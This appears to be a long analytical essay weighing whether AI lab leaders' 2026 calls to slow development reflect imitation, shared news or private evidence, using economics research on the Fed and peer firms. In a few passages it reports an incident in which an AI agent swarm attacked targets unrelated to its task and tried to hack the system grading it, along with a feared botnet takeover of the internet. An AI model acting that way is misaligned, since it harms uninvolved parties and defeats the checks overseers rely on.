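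Contagion does not always disappear, however. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) found that doctors influenced one another's adoption of a new product even after allowing for marketing, and that the strength of this influence depended partly on how heavily the colleague used the product. This makes contagion more believable, because an advertising campaign that reached everyone would not explain why heavy users had more effect on their colleagues.

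For AI executives, the counterpart of drug advertising might be lobbying, investors' questions, or a week when many journalists ask about extinction. A researcher who left these influences out of the analysis could easily mistake their effects for imitation.

The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and private economic forecasters are a closer parallel to rival lab heads, since they watch the same economy and issue judgements within weeks of one another. An unexpected rise in interest rates should slow growth, so forecasters should lower their growth forecasts. Yet across 120 Fed announcements between 1995 and 2014, an unexpected rise of one percentage point went with an increase of about 0.92 points in the average growth forecast. Some economists concluded that forecasters were learning from the Fed, taking a rate rise as a sign that the Fed knew the economy was stronger than they had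 thought.

Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the “Fed Information Effect”*, argued that the Fed and the forecasters were responding to the same public news. The forecasters answer a survey in the first few days of each month, and the Fed's announcements came on the 17th on average. Between the two, the government usually publishes its employment report and many other figures, so by the next survey forecasters had seen these as well as the Fed's decision. The eight announcements that contributed most to the puzzling result came in months when the economy was plainly weakening or strengthening, such as January 2008.

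Bauer and Swanson argue that a Fed decision based on public news could still surprise investors, who had seen the news but underestimated how strongly the Fed would respond to it.

Adding economic news to the calculation reversed the puzzling relationship. Unexpected rate rises then went with lower growth forecasts, as standard theory predicts. A model based mainly on economic news explained 64% of the variation in changes to unemployment forecasts, 40% for growth and 31% for inflation. In the original studies' samples, the Fed's surprises alone explained at most 6%.

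Bauer and Swanson also surveyed the panel's 52 forecasters, who generally said that they either did not revise their forecasts after a Fed announcement or revised them in the direction that theory predicts. The Fed's internal forecasts had been about as accurate as the private ones, so forecasters had little to gain from following the Fed's. The findings apply to the Fed's formal rate announcements, and Bauer and Swanson did not extend them to speeches, which are closer to lab heads' statements.

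The method works because economists know when each figure came out and what investors had expected it to be. Nobody has a similar record for evidence about AI danger. But a researcher could easily imitate the survey by asking lab heads what they changed their minds about, when they did so, and what they had read beforehand.

### The weeks before 12 September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival labs endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of each other. They had plenty of public news to react to.

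- In late July, employees of AI companies asked the US government to preserve the option of slowing AI development. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, OpenAI's model had hacked Hugging Face only days earlier.
- By early August, AI executives were promoting competing plans for superintelligence in Washington, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described. Later that week OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.
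- On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him.
- On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.
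- Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.
- On Wednesday 9 September, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better methods of alignment.
- Also in the days before the joint endorsements, OpenAI published a policy statement by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. Lehane said the company would support international rules on when AI development should slow or stop, as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported.
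- By Friday 11 September, members of Congress were pressing the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to keep it in session to deal with AI.

Any of these could have been the common shock, and they came too close together for timing to show which one it was. Press reports emphasised Coxon's resignation. Murphy (2026), in *Altman, Musk Back Anthropic's Call to Slow AI Development*, noted that the executives' calls came days after it. But Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, cautioned that Dario Amodei's essay, which began the sequence on Saturday, was not necessarily a direct response to the resignation.

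In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two other reasons. One was that AI progress had accelerated since roughly the summer, which he judged partly from what he could see inside Anthropic. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which every lab head knew about. He could have started writing before Coxon resigned and then chosen that week to publish, in which case the resignation would explain the date but not the argument.

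Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had also worked for the same company, so their warnings that week were not three independent ones.

### Nine hours of agreement

Amodei published his 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Elon Musk quoted it an hour later and wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman posted that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed work. Berkowitz set out this timeline the next day.

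All three replies refer to Amodei or his essay, so the essay almost certainly determined their timing and topic. Naming a peer shows that the speaker knows what the peer said, but not that he would otherwise have stayed silent or that his beliefs had changed.

On Friday, before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. The interview came out on Saturday, but he could not have been responding to the essay when he gave it, unless he knew the essay was coming. Lehane's statement and the decision to slow Astra came even earlier. Altman had evidently committed himself to caution before Amodei published.

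Suppose Altman had a 40% chance of citing safety work in that Friday's interview if he had his own reasons for caution, and a 10% chance if he took up the subject only because Amodei did (both numbers are invented). The interview then multiplies by four the odds that he had his own reasons. Saturday's post hardly changes those odds, because he would have written it in either case. But his own reasons could have been evidence of danger, pressure from Congress or a wish to calm the public after Coxon's post, and the interview doesn't show which.

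Amodei's influence on Altman is easier to see in the details. Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Like the misspelled tag on Flickr, a measure this specific is less likely to occur to two people independently than a general call for caution. But Altman may have adopted it because it was a good idea. A company can copy a rival's safety measure without sharing its estimate of the risk, and Altman's post contained no estimate.

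Musk looks more like someone who changed his mind, since Berkowitz wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But in March 2023, before announcing his own AI company, Musk signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months, so his 2026 post could have been a return to an old opinion. As with the Fed, a surprising response doesn't have to reflect new information from a peer, because observers may have underestimated how strongly Musk would react to public incidents. If he did change his mind that morning, it was about slowing down rather than about the size of the risk, since he had put the risk of catastrophe at around 20% well before then.

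Hassabis replied last, when three rivals had already taken a position and his silence would have been conspicuous. Reputational herding should be strongest in that situation. But he had expressed a similar view months earlier at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he and Amodei both said it would probably be better to go more slowly (Transformer, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*). The pressure may therefore have affected when he spoke more than what he thought. His reservation about the details also suggests that he was not just repeating the others.

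### Whether the executives had conferred

Neither of Berkowitz's reports mentions any contact between the four men before the essay appeared, and their posts don't resemble a joint statement. If they had agreed on a text, they probably wouldn't have spread their posts over nine hours, and Hassabis would have had less reason to say that the details needed work.

Altman's speed is harder to interpret. The essay takes about 15 minutes to read, but large companies don't usually decide on a Saturday to give outsiders the same access as employees. OpenAI may already have been considering the measure, Altman may have decided on the spot, or he may have had advance notice of the essay. Advance notice would weaken the evidence from Friday's interview, because he could already have been responding to the essay.

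The executives would also have had a reason to keep any such talks quiet, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree between themselves. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption from antitrust law before working on safety, but that doesn't show whether he had spoken to his rivals. The public record doesn't settle whether any talks took place. Dated drafts of the essay and the replies, or the messages exchanged that week, would be far more informative than the times of the posts.

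### Votes, shares and recruits

The four labs also faced the same political threat. The congressional elections were 51 days away, voters disliked data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it hadn't chosen. All four companies had this incentive in the same weeks, so it could have produced the cluster of statements even if nobody had copied anyone or learned anything new about the danger. This explanation fits the timing about as well as the Hugging Face incident does.

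Their stock-market motives were less alike. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, while OpenAI had just postponed its own sale. A warning of doom might frighten Anthropic's investors or impress them. Observers disagreed even about Hubinger's post, which some called a communications disaster and others called fear marketing. OpenAI's delay looks more costly than a post on social media, which makes its stated concern somewhat more credible. But a company that wanted to postpone for financial reasons might also prefer to cite safety.

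Musk also had a reason to stay on good terms with Amodei, because Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres. But a real slowdown might reduce demand for the computing power he was selling. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei was arguing for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic. Anthropic's main rivals endorsed the essay within hours, which would be odd if that was its purpose. They would have had more reason to endorse it if they expected the rules to hold back smaller competitors and leave all the large labs better off.

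Competition for staff could also spread a position from one lab to another. In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei recalled asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few did, he wrote, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quoted the passage and worried that candidates might praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

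This is unusually direct testimony that AI companies imitate one another, but it comes from the executive who takes credit for being imitated, and it concerns safety practices rather than beliefs about risk. Still, if researchers prefer to work for a lab head who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, his rivals have a reason to sound as worried as he does.

### Three calls on one anniversary

Executives at the leading labs again spoke out within hours of one another on Monday 30 November 2026, *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported two days later. Amodei's second essay proposed mandatory risk assessments, government power to block dangerous training, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Hassabis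 endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. In an interview that week, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

In September, one man wrote an essay and three others replied to it. In November, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI published long documents within a few hours of each other. That was hardly enough time to write one in response to the other, so the close timing is evidence against copying on the day. The proposals also differed. Amodei wanted to limit how fast labs could use one model to build the next, while Altman and Brockman proposed thresholds of intelligence that a lab could cross only after proving its safeguards. If one side had copied the other, the proposals would probably have been more similar.

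They may have published on the same day because it was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. Two companies that each wanted attention for a statement about AI's future could have picked that Monday without consulting each other. Hassabis may simply have been responding to Burnham.

They also all had recent news to react to. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. On the Monday itself, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. That disclosure is unlikely to have been the trigger, because the two documents must have been largely finished by then.

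Amodei and OpenAI's leaders wrote separately in November, but their statements were less independent than that suggests. They had spent eleven weeks reading and answering one another, and on 29 September the labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. By November, each lab head knew his rivals' positions and would have found it awkward to retreat from his own. Even if nobody coordinated the statements of 30 November, any agreement after the accord followed open coordination among the labs.

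### Executives who disagreed

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown in September. He had seen the same public news as his rivals, so the news alone can't explain why they agreed. The rivals may have had more alarming private evidence, different commercial interests or a greater fear of standing apart from the group. His dissent also shows that a lab head could refuse to join in, although refusing may have been easier for him than for Altman or Hassabis, who had already expressed concern.

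Much of the division predated the September news. The Next Web reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others had backed an open letter in July arguing that openly available models were the path to safety. Amodei and Hassabis had favoured a slower pace since Davos. The September news seems largely to have led people to restate existing positions more forcefully. This fits selection and long-standing incentives better than sudden imitation, with Musk as the possible exception.

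Berkowitz also noted that nobody in China seemed to be having a similar change of heart. Chinese lab heads could read about the Hugging Face incident too, but they have different peers and answer to a different government. Their silence is what one would expect if the American agreement depended on rivals' opinions or on pressure from Congress, but also if Chinese lab heads were just as worried and thought it unwise to say so in public.

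David Sacks disagreed both times, and by November he was co-chairing the president's council on science and technology. He again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, arguing that large labs could absorb the fixed costs of complying with it but the many companies making small custom models could not. Even if he is right, the large labs had the same motive before September, so that motive alone can't explain why they all spoke on that Saturday.

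## What private information can show

Public statements and their dates don't show what lab heads knew when they spoke, or what they would have said to people they trusted. Economists have studied both in other settings. Some looked for news that concerned only one company and checked whether its rivals still changed their plans. Others compared what central bankers said when they expected their words to stay private with what they said when they expected them to become public.

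### News about one company

To detect copying, a researcher needs something that moves one member of a group but gives the others no reason of their own to move. In *Do Peer Firms Affect Corporate Financial Policy?*, Leary and Roberts (2014) looked for it in share prices to test whether companies copy their rivals' borrowing.

Their data covered 9,126 American companies in 217 industries between 1965 and 2008. For each company, they used up to five years of past returns to estimate how its shares usually moved with the market and with the rest of its industry. They then subtracted the return this pattern predicted for the next year from the actual return. For example, if a hypothetical company's shares rose 20% when the pattern implied 12%, they would treat the remaining 8 points as news about that company alone. The subtraction removed most of the shared news, reducing the correlation between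 a company's return and its rivals' average from 0.37 to 0.02.

A company whose shares have done unusually well tends to sell new shares and rely less on debt. Leary and Roberts found that its rivals then relied less on debt too, although the good news wasn't about them. When rivals' average debt ratio rose by one standard deviation, about 14 percentage points, the company's own ratio rose by about 10 points, a larger effect than that of any other influence they measured.

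Companies seemed to react to their rivals' changes in debt rather than to the news those rivals had received. Among companies whose rivals had received similar news, debt ratios fell by about 4 points where the rivals had cut their debt most and rose by about 6 where they had raised it most. Among companies whose rivals had changed their debt by similar amounts, the rivals' news made a difference of less than 2 points.

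The subtraction might not have removed every common cause, so Leary and Roberts also tested news about the rivals' customers, using only customers that were in a different industry and didn't also buy from the company itself. The effect shrank slightly but remained. It nearly vanished when they substituted random companies from the customers' industries, although more of these placebo results were statistically significant than chance would explain. If the news about rivals had concerned the whole industry's prospects, companies would probably also have changed their investment, research spending or dividends in response, but they didn't.

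Researchers dispute the size of the effect. Leary and Roberts's estimate corresponds to a value of about 0.73 for b, the weight on the group's average in Manski's model. Grieser, Hadlock and colleagues (2022), in *Network effects in corporate financial policies*, estimated about 0.20 and argued that earlier work had substantially overstated the influence. The difference matters a great deal in a small group. Suppose something directly raises one company's debt ratio by 10 points in an industry of four, and each company responds to the average of the other three. The other companies' ratios would each rise by about 7 points under the higher estimate, but by less than 1 point under the lower one.

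The study also does not establish why companies followed others. Smaller and less successful companies followed the leaders of their industry, but the leaders did not follow them. The followers may have wanted to learn from better-informed rivals, or their managers may have wanted to look as good as the leaders' managers. Competition could also explain the pattern, since a heavily indebted company is vulnerable if a rival with less debt starts a price war.

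### When imitators know the cause

The test is harder when executives imitate each other only for good reason. Suppose a flood destroys lab A's data centre and A's chief executive starts to sound gloomy. If the head of lab B knows about the flood, he learns nothing about the dangers of AI from A's gloom and has no reason to imitate it.

*Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (Bustamante and Frésard, 2017) argues that a company should ignore changes in a rival's investment in new capacity that have no bearing on its own prospects. Leary and Roberts accepted that learning could explain their result only if managers can't tell which part of a rival's behaviour reflects news about that rival alone. A test for learning therefore needs an event that changes what one company knows about the situation the companies all share. An event that matters only to that company can reveal a wish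 to conform among the others, but a well-informed learner won't react to it.

Bustamante and Frésard used geography to find such events. Suppose a furniture maker in Austin has a rival in Boston. If shoe and optical companies in Boston start investing more, the Boston furniture maker has probably heard the same encouraging local news and will invest more too. The Austin company can't hear that news directly, but it can see what its Boston rival does. In data on more than 6,000 companies from 1996 to 2011, a one-standard-deviation rise in rivals' investment raised a company's own investment by about 10% of its average. The influence was stronger on smaller companies with less precise information. Bustamante and Frésard thought reputational herding was an unlikely explanation.

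There is little such distance between AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, where their staff hear much of the same talk. Google DeepMind is in London, so a confidential warning from British officials to Demis Hassabis would come closer to what the test requires. It would work only if the other lab heads learned the substance of the warning solely from his public statements.

Researchers also cannot simply repeat the calculation with share prices. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when their leaders called for slower development in September 2026, and four labs over a few years would provide too little data to replace 80,279 yearly observations.

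### One lab's accident and everyone's models

Leary and Roberts considered using dramatic events, such as accounting scandals and the accidental deaths of chief executives, but decided against it. Such events are rare and usually affect rivals directly. For example, BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico changed the regulation and legal liabilities that every oil company could expect.

The Hugging Face incident resembles the oil spill. OpenAI's models carried out the attack, but rival labs build their models in similar ways, so their leaders had good reason to worry about their own. Amodei made this argument in his September essay, writing that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure and that every frontier lab should act as if it had happened to them. The stronger this argument is, the less the incident helps to detect copying.

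Suppose that after an incident at lab A, the head of A raises their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 10%, and the head of lab B then moves from 5% to 8%. All 3 points of B's increase are imitation if A's accident is irrelevant to B's models, but none are if anyone who read the incident report carefully would have added 3 points for B's models too. A researcher who assumes that the incident should matter at most half as much to B as to A can attribute at most 2.5 points to the evidence, which leaves at least half a point for A's influence. Like Manski's other ranges, this one is only as credible as the assumption behind it.

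A better test would separate the effect of rivals' news from the effect of rivals' actions. Some incidents become public without the affected lab's head warning of catastrophe. If other lab heads become equally worried whether or not he gives a warning, they are probably responding to the incident, but if they become worried only when he gives one, his warning probably matters. The researcher would have to compare incidents of similar severity, because the worst ones are likely to alarm everybody. This would be difficult because there have been few incidents of any kind.

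An alarming test result that stayed inside lab A for several months would be even more informative. If A's head began to sound worried, and B's head did too before he could have heard of the result or obtained a similar one, A's head probably influenced him. The result's eventual publication would offer another check. If B's head had already guessed the result from the tone of A's head, the news should change his views less than those of someone who hadn't been listening to A's head. Both checks require dated internal documents from both companies.

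### Meetings whose members expected privacy

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. Staff had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had typed up the tapes before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish each transcript five years after the meeting.

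Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought no outsider would ever read it with what the same people said once they expected publication. Members gained a new audience that autumn without receiving any new kind of evidence about the economy. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested whether the prospect of publication made committee members more reluctant to disagree, and found that they became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. The working-paper version (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reports this for both the interest rate and the "bias", the committee's signal about where rates might go next.

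Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, objected that disagreement with Greenspan was already low, that it fell only slightly, and that Meade and Stasavage had compared just the three years before the change with the three years after. New members had made the committee more moderate in that time, and Greenspan may have sought more agreement.

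Gardner and Woolley counted words and phrases associated with reasoning in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. After allowing for who was chair and for other differences between meetings, they found that publication had no significant effect on the amount of reasoning. The share of sentences containing these words and phrases rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after it, but the rise began around August 1987, when Greenspan became chair. The lack of a significant effect doesn't refute Meade and Stasavage, because a member can give plenty of reasons for agreeing with the chair.

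In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared members with one another to separate the effect of publication from that of other changes. Newcomers have the most to gain from impressing outsiders, because a member with decades at the Fed already has a reputation. A recession or a change in Greenspan's style would affect both groups in the same meetings. If newcomers change more than veterans when publication begins, concern for their reputation is a plausible reason.

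The study covers the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, over the four years before and after it. The table gives results for the part of the meeting in which members debated what to do about interest rates. All changes are percentages of the average before November 1993.

| Measure in the policy debate | Average change across members | Change for a newcomer relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed |
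|---|---|---|
| Statements made | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +45% | +78% |
| Estimated probability of not disagreeing with Greenspan | −1% (not significant) | +3.5% |

Newcomers took less part in the back-and-forth and kept to a narrower range of topics. They also became less likely to disagree with Greenspan, but only by about 3 percentage points relative to veterans. Hansen and colleagues estimated this probability from the topics members discussed. When they used Meade and Stasavage's record of disagreement instead, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. They repeated the analysis as if publication had begun in October 1990 and found almost no significant differences, so newcomers don't seem to have been changing in this way before publication actually began.

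Publicity also appears to have made newcomers work harder. In the earlier part of each meeting, when members gave prepared assessments of the economy, newcomers cited far more numbers than before, relative to veterans, and raised topics that their colleagues had not. Their topics became better predictors of what others, including Greenspan, discussed later. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from better preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity.

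The transcripts don't capture every private conversation. A former governor recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Members who fear publication can speak frankly in conversations like these instead. Hansen and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain their findings, which became stronger when they left out the governors, who worked in the same buildings as Greenspan.

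### What a gap reveals

In the Greenspan years, members disagreed about the interest rate roughly 30% of the time in discussion but cast dissenting votes only 7.5% of the time. Outsiders who saw only the votes would have overestimated how much the members agreed.

The head of an AI lab might tell his board that the chance of catastrophe is 3%, and tell a conference on the same day that it is 10%. He has the same evidence on both occasions, so the gap suggests that he is protecting his reputation or has some other reason to please the conference. If his public figure rises and falls with his rivals' figures while his private one stays the same, the more likely motive is fear of standing out. If he says 10% in public whatever his rivals say, he may be trying to win over regulators or investors.

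The direction of the gap between private and public statements matters too. Some economic models predict that experts who are sure of their own ability will anti-herd in public, exaggerating how much they disagree with others. A researcher who took every gap for conformity would mistake such an executive for a conformist. People also prepare better for an audience, as the Fed's newcomers showed. A chief executive may say 3% off the cuff at dinner and 10% on stage because he checked the evidence in between.

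If B gives the same estimate in private and in public, he may still have copied A. Suppose B's own tests support an estimate of 2%, but A's warning persuades him that A has seen something worse, and he comes to believe 8%. He then sincerely tells both his board and the conference 8%, although 6 of those 8 percentage points come from A.

Executives have audiences in private too. Many researchers join AI labs because they worry about the technology, so a chief executive may find it harder to sound relaxed about it in front of them than on television. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay from late 2024, quoted an anonymous employee of a leading lab who had discussed extinction with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and usually found genuine concern. This is evidence that the labs' warnings are sincere, but those conversations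 may have been among colleagues who expected one another to be concerned.

According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to meet him in 2014 and urged him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg reportedly didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Musk kept warning about AI anyway. Zuckerberg's private position matched his public one, since in 2016 he called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. But the reason he gave Musk was about politics rather than evidence.

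### Emails and testimony from Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission made the founders' early emails public. The founders wrote them to one another, with no legal duty to be candid and no reason to expect other readers. In this respect the emails resemble the Fed's transcripts from before 1993. Court rules later required both sides to hand over relevant documents, but their lawyers chose which emails to put forward, whereas the Fed released transcripts of whole meetings.

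In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. Three months earlier he had written on his blog that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His private and public views in 2015 seem to have been close. Altman and Musk held these worries before OpenAI existed, which supports selection as an explanation for part of today's agreement. But their views weren't necessarily independent, because they discussed the subject with each other in the emails.

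The emails are less useful for later years. In November 2023 Altman said publicly that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. Obsolete suggested that pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators had softened what AI founders said as their companies grew, but allowed that their views might really have changed. Private messages from 2023 could help show which explanation is right. But anyone whose emails a court has published will probably write more carefully, and may make phone calls instead.

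Unlike people writing emails, witnesses testify under oath, for a judge and jury, and can face prosecution if they lie. They still choose what to emphasise. It helped Musk's case to show that he had founded OpenAI out of concern for safety, and OpenAI's to show that he had wanted control. Sworn answers are most useful for facts that other records can confirm, such as who met whom and who had seen a document by a given date. Those facts can help show whether executives learned from one another or coordinated, which the published statements do not settle.

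### Warnings to investors and regulators

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. American securities law requires such a company to describe the material risks of investing in it, and investors can sue if the filing misleads them or leaves out something important. Lawyers usually draft these descriptions, and the chief executive signs the document.

The risk factors in a company's filings are better evidence of its legal incentives than of its executives' beliefs. The threat of lawsuits discourages false reassurance, but it also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because a risk they mention is harder to sue over than one they omit. A passage about catastrophe in a filing would therefore not show that the executives think it likely. Lawyers also borrow wording from earlier filings, so two AI companies could describe the same risk in nearly the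 same words without either chief executive having influenced the other.

Specific factual statements in a filing are more useful. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI greatly speeds up AI research. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company told investors that it had met this threshold, but it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In September, Amodei had written that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Both statements can be true if the threshold measures something narrower than overall progress. Still, the company used more cautious language with investors, who could sue it.

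Company risk reports have a different audience. Anthropic published a redacted one in August 2026, and Amodei cited it as part of the company's work to inform the public. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish information about how they assess catastrophic risks. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may withhold trade secrets and security details. A risk report can show what evidence a lab had at a certain date, which is relevant to both private signals and common information, but the lab writes the report and decides what to leave out.

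### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also judged that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

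METR wrote its assessment for the public, and its duties came from its agreement with Anthropic, not from securities law. Of all these documents, the assessment comes closest to showing what a lab head could see that outsiders couldn't. It supports the first reason Amodei gave for his September essay, and makes it less likely that he invented the acceleration to justify a position he had taken for commercial or political reasons. It can't show that the data changed his mind, because he could already have wanted slower development and welcomed the support.

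Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers must take much of the assessment on trust. If rival lab heads couldn't see this evidence either, it can't have been common information when they endorsed Amodei's essay in September. They must have had similar evidence of their own, trusted his account, or endorsed the essay for other reasons, such as the Hugging Face incident or pressure from Congress.

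An evaluator that works with several labs can also carry information between them. *Analyst Coverage Networks and Corporate Financial Policies* (2023) found that companies respond to the borrowing decisions of others covered by the same stock analysts, and that the analysts help transmit this influence. METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in August and assessed Anthropic in the autumn. Even if its staff kept every secret, the questions they asked at one lab could reflect what had worried them at another, so both labs could become alarmed about the same thing without speaking to each other.

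### Amodei's reasons and his rivals' evidence

In his essay, Amodei explains in unusual detail why he changed his mind. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that by 2026 the models had become so informative that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

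Amodei feared that the acceleration could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI systems. His other reason for writing the essay was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task, tried to hack the system grading it, and sacrificed some of its own members for the group. The damage was small, but he worried that a more capable swarm with the same faults might, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

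On this account, Amodei was responding partly to private evidence and partly to a common shock, not to his rivals' opinions. But a person's account of his own motives can be incomplete. His essay's title came from the phrase "pacing the frontier" in the open letter that AI company employees had published in July, and he linked to the letter's website. Like the misspelled tags on Flickr, borrowed wording is good evidence of contact. It suggests that his reference group included employees at his own company and its rivals, although he could have taken the phrase from them and the worry from his data.

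He also hoped that others would follow him. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called the influence of Anthropic's recruits on its rivals part of a "Race to the Top", and wrote that customers and the media sometimes add to it. Anthropic has since begun working with the embedded evaluators he promised in September, and the White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. If rivals now admit evaluators, it will be hard to tell whether they did so because of the evidence or because of competition.

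It is easier to tell whether the rivals have seen similar incidents in their own systems than whether they have seen the same acceleration. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed attacks by their models, and Amodei wrote that similar incidents had happened across the industry. For the acceleration, he pointed to descriptions by OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR's assessment supports Anthropic's. He cited nothing comparable on acceleration from Google DeepMind or Musk's company. As the press reported their 12 September replies, Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with the essay but gave no measurements from their own labs.

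Matching measurements from different labs would strengthen the case for common information, but they wouldn't be fully independent evidence. The labs train similar models by similar methods, and a flaw in a widely used test could mislead all of them.

Differences between the labs would be more revealing. Suppose an evaluator measured the acceleration at four labs in the same month, before any had seen the others' results, and found that progress had doubled in speed at two labs and hardly changed at the others. If lab heads were responding to their own data, the heads of the first two should be more worried. If all four gave equally urgent warnings, the heads of the other two must have been relying on something besides their own measurements, such as a rival's statements, a public scare or the fear of being the only one to stay calm.

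## What existing lists of AI leaders' estimates can support

Nobody has published comparable measurements from inside several labs, so comparisons of lab heads' views usually start from a list of their public estimates. Five collections cover most of the executives. None of the compilers set out to test for copying, and each chose people differently.

### Who is on the lists

PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, publishes the *List of p(doom) values*. The list covers 22 named people and four surveyed groups, and includes five physical dangers for comparison, such as a shark attack and ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette. PauseAI states no rule for choosing the people. Only two of the 22, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, run leading AI labs. Some job titles are out of date; for example, the list describes Paul Christiano as head of AI safety at a US government institute, though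 he has since joined OpenAI's board, and Yann LeCun as a Meta employee, though he has left and founded AMI Labs.

PauseAI sorts its entries by probability, so each range needs a single position. Amodei is just above one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a 1 in 6 risk, and Musk is a little below it. This order fits the midpoints of the ranges they have given, 17.5% for Amodei (10% to 25%) and 15% for Musk (10% to 20%). If PauseAI had used the "around 20%" that Axios gives for Musk, he would have ranked above Amodei.

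A longer online table, which volunteers edit, lists 39 people. They include the heads of four labs (Amodei, Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis), but also a live streamer and two technology journalists. The rule the volunteers follow is unclear. Altman and Hassabis each have an entry of ">0%", although neither gave a number. Sundar Pichai has no entry, although he called the risk "actually pretty high" on a podcast. The host, Lex Fridman, has one because he gave his own figure of 10% in the same conversation.

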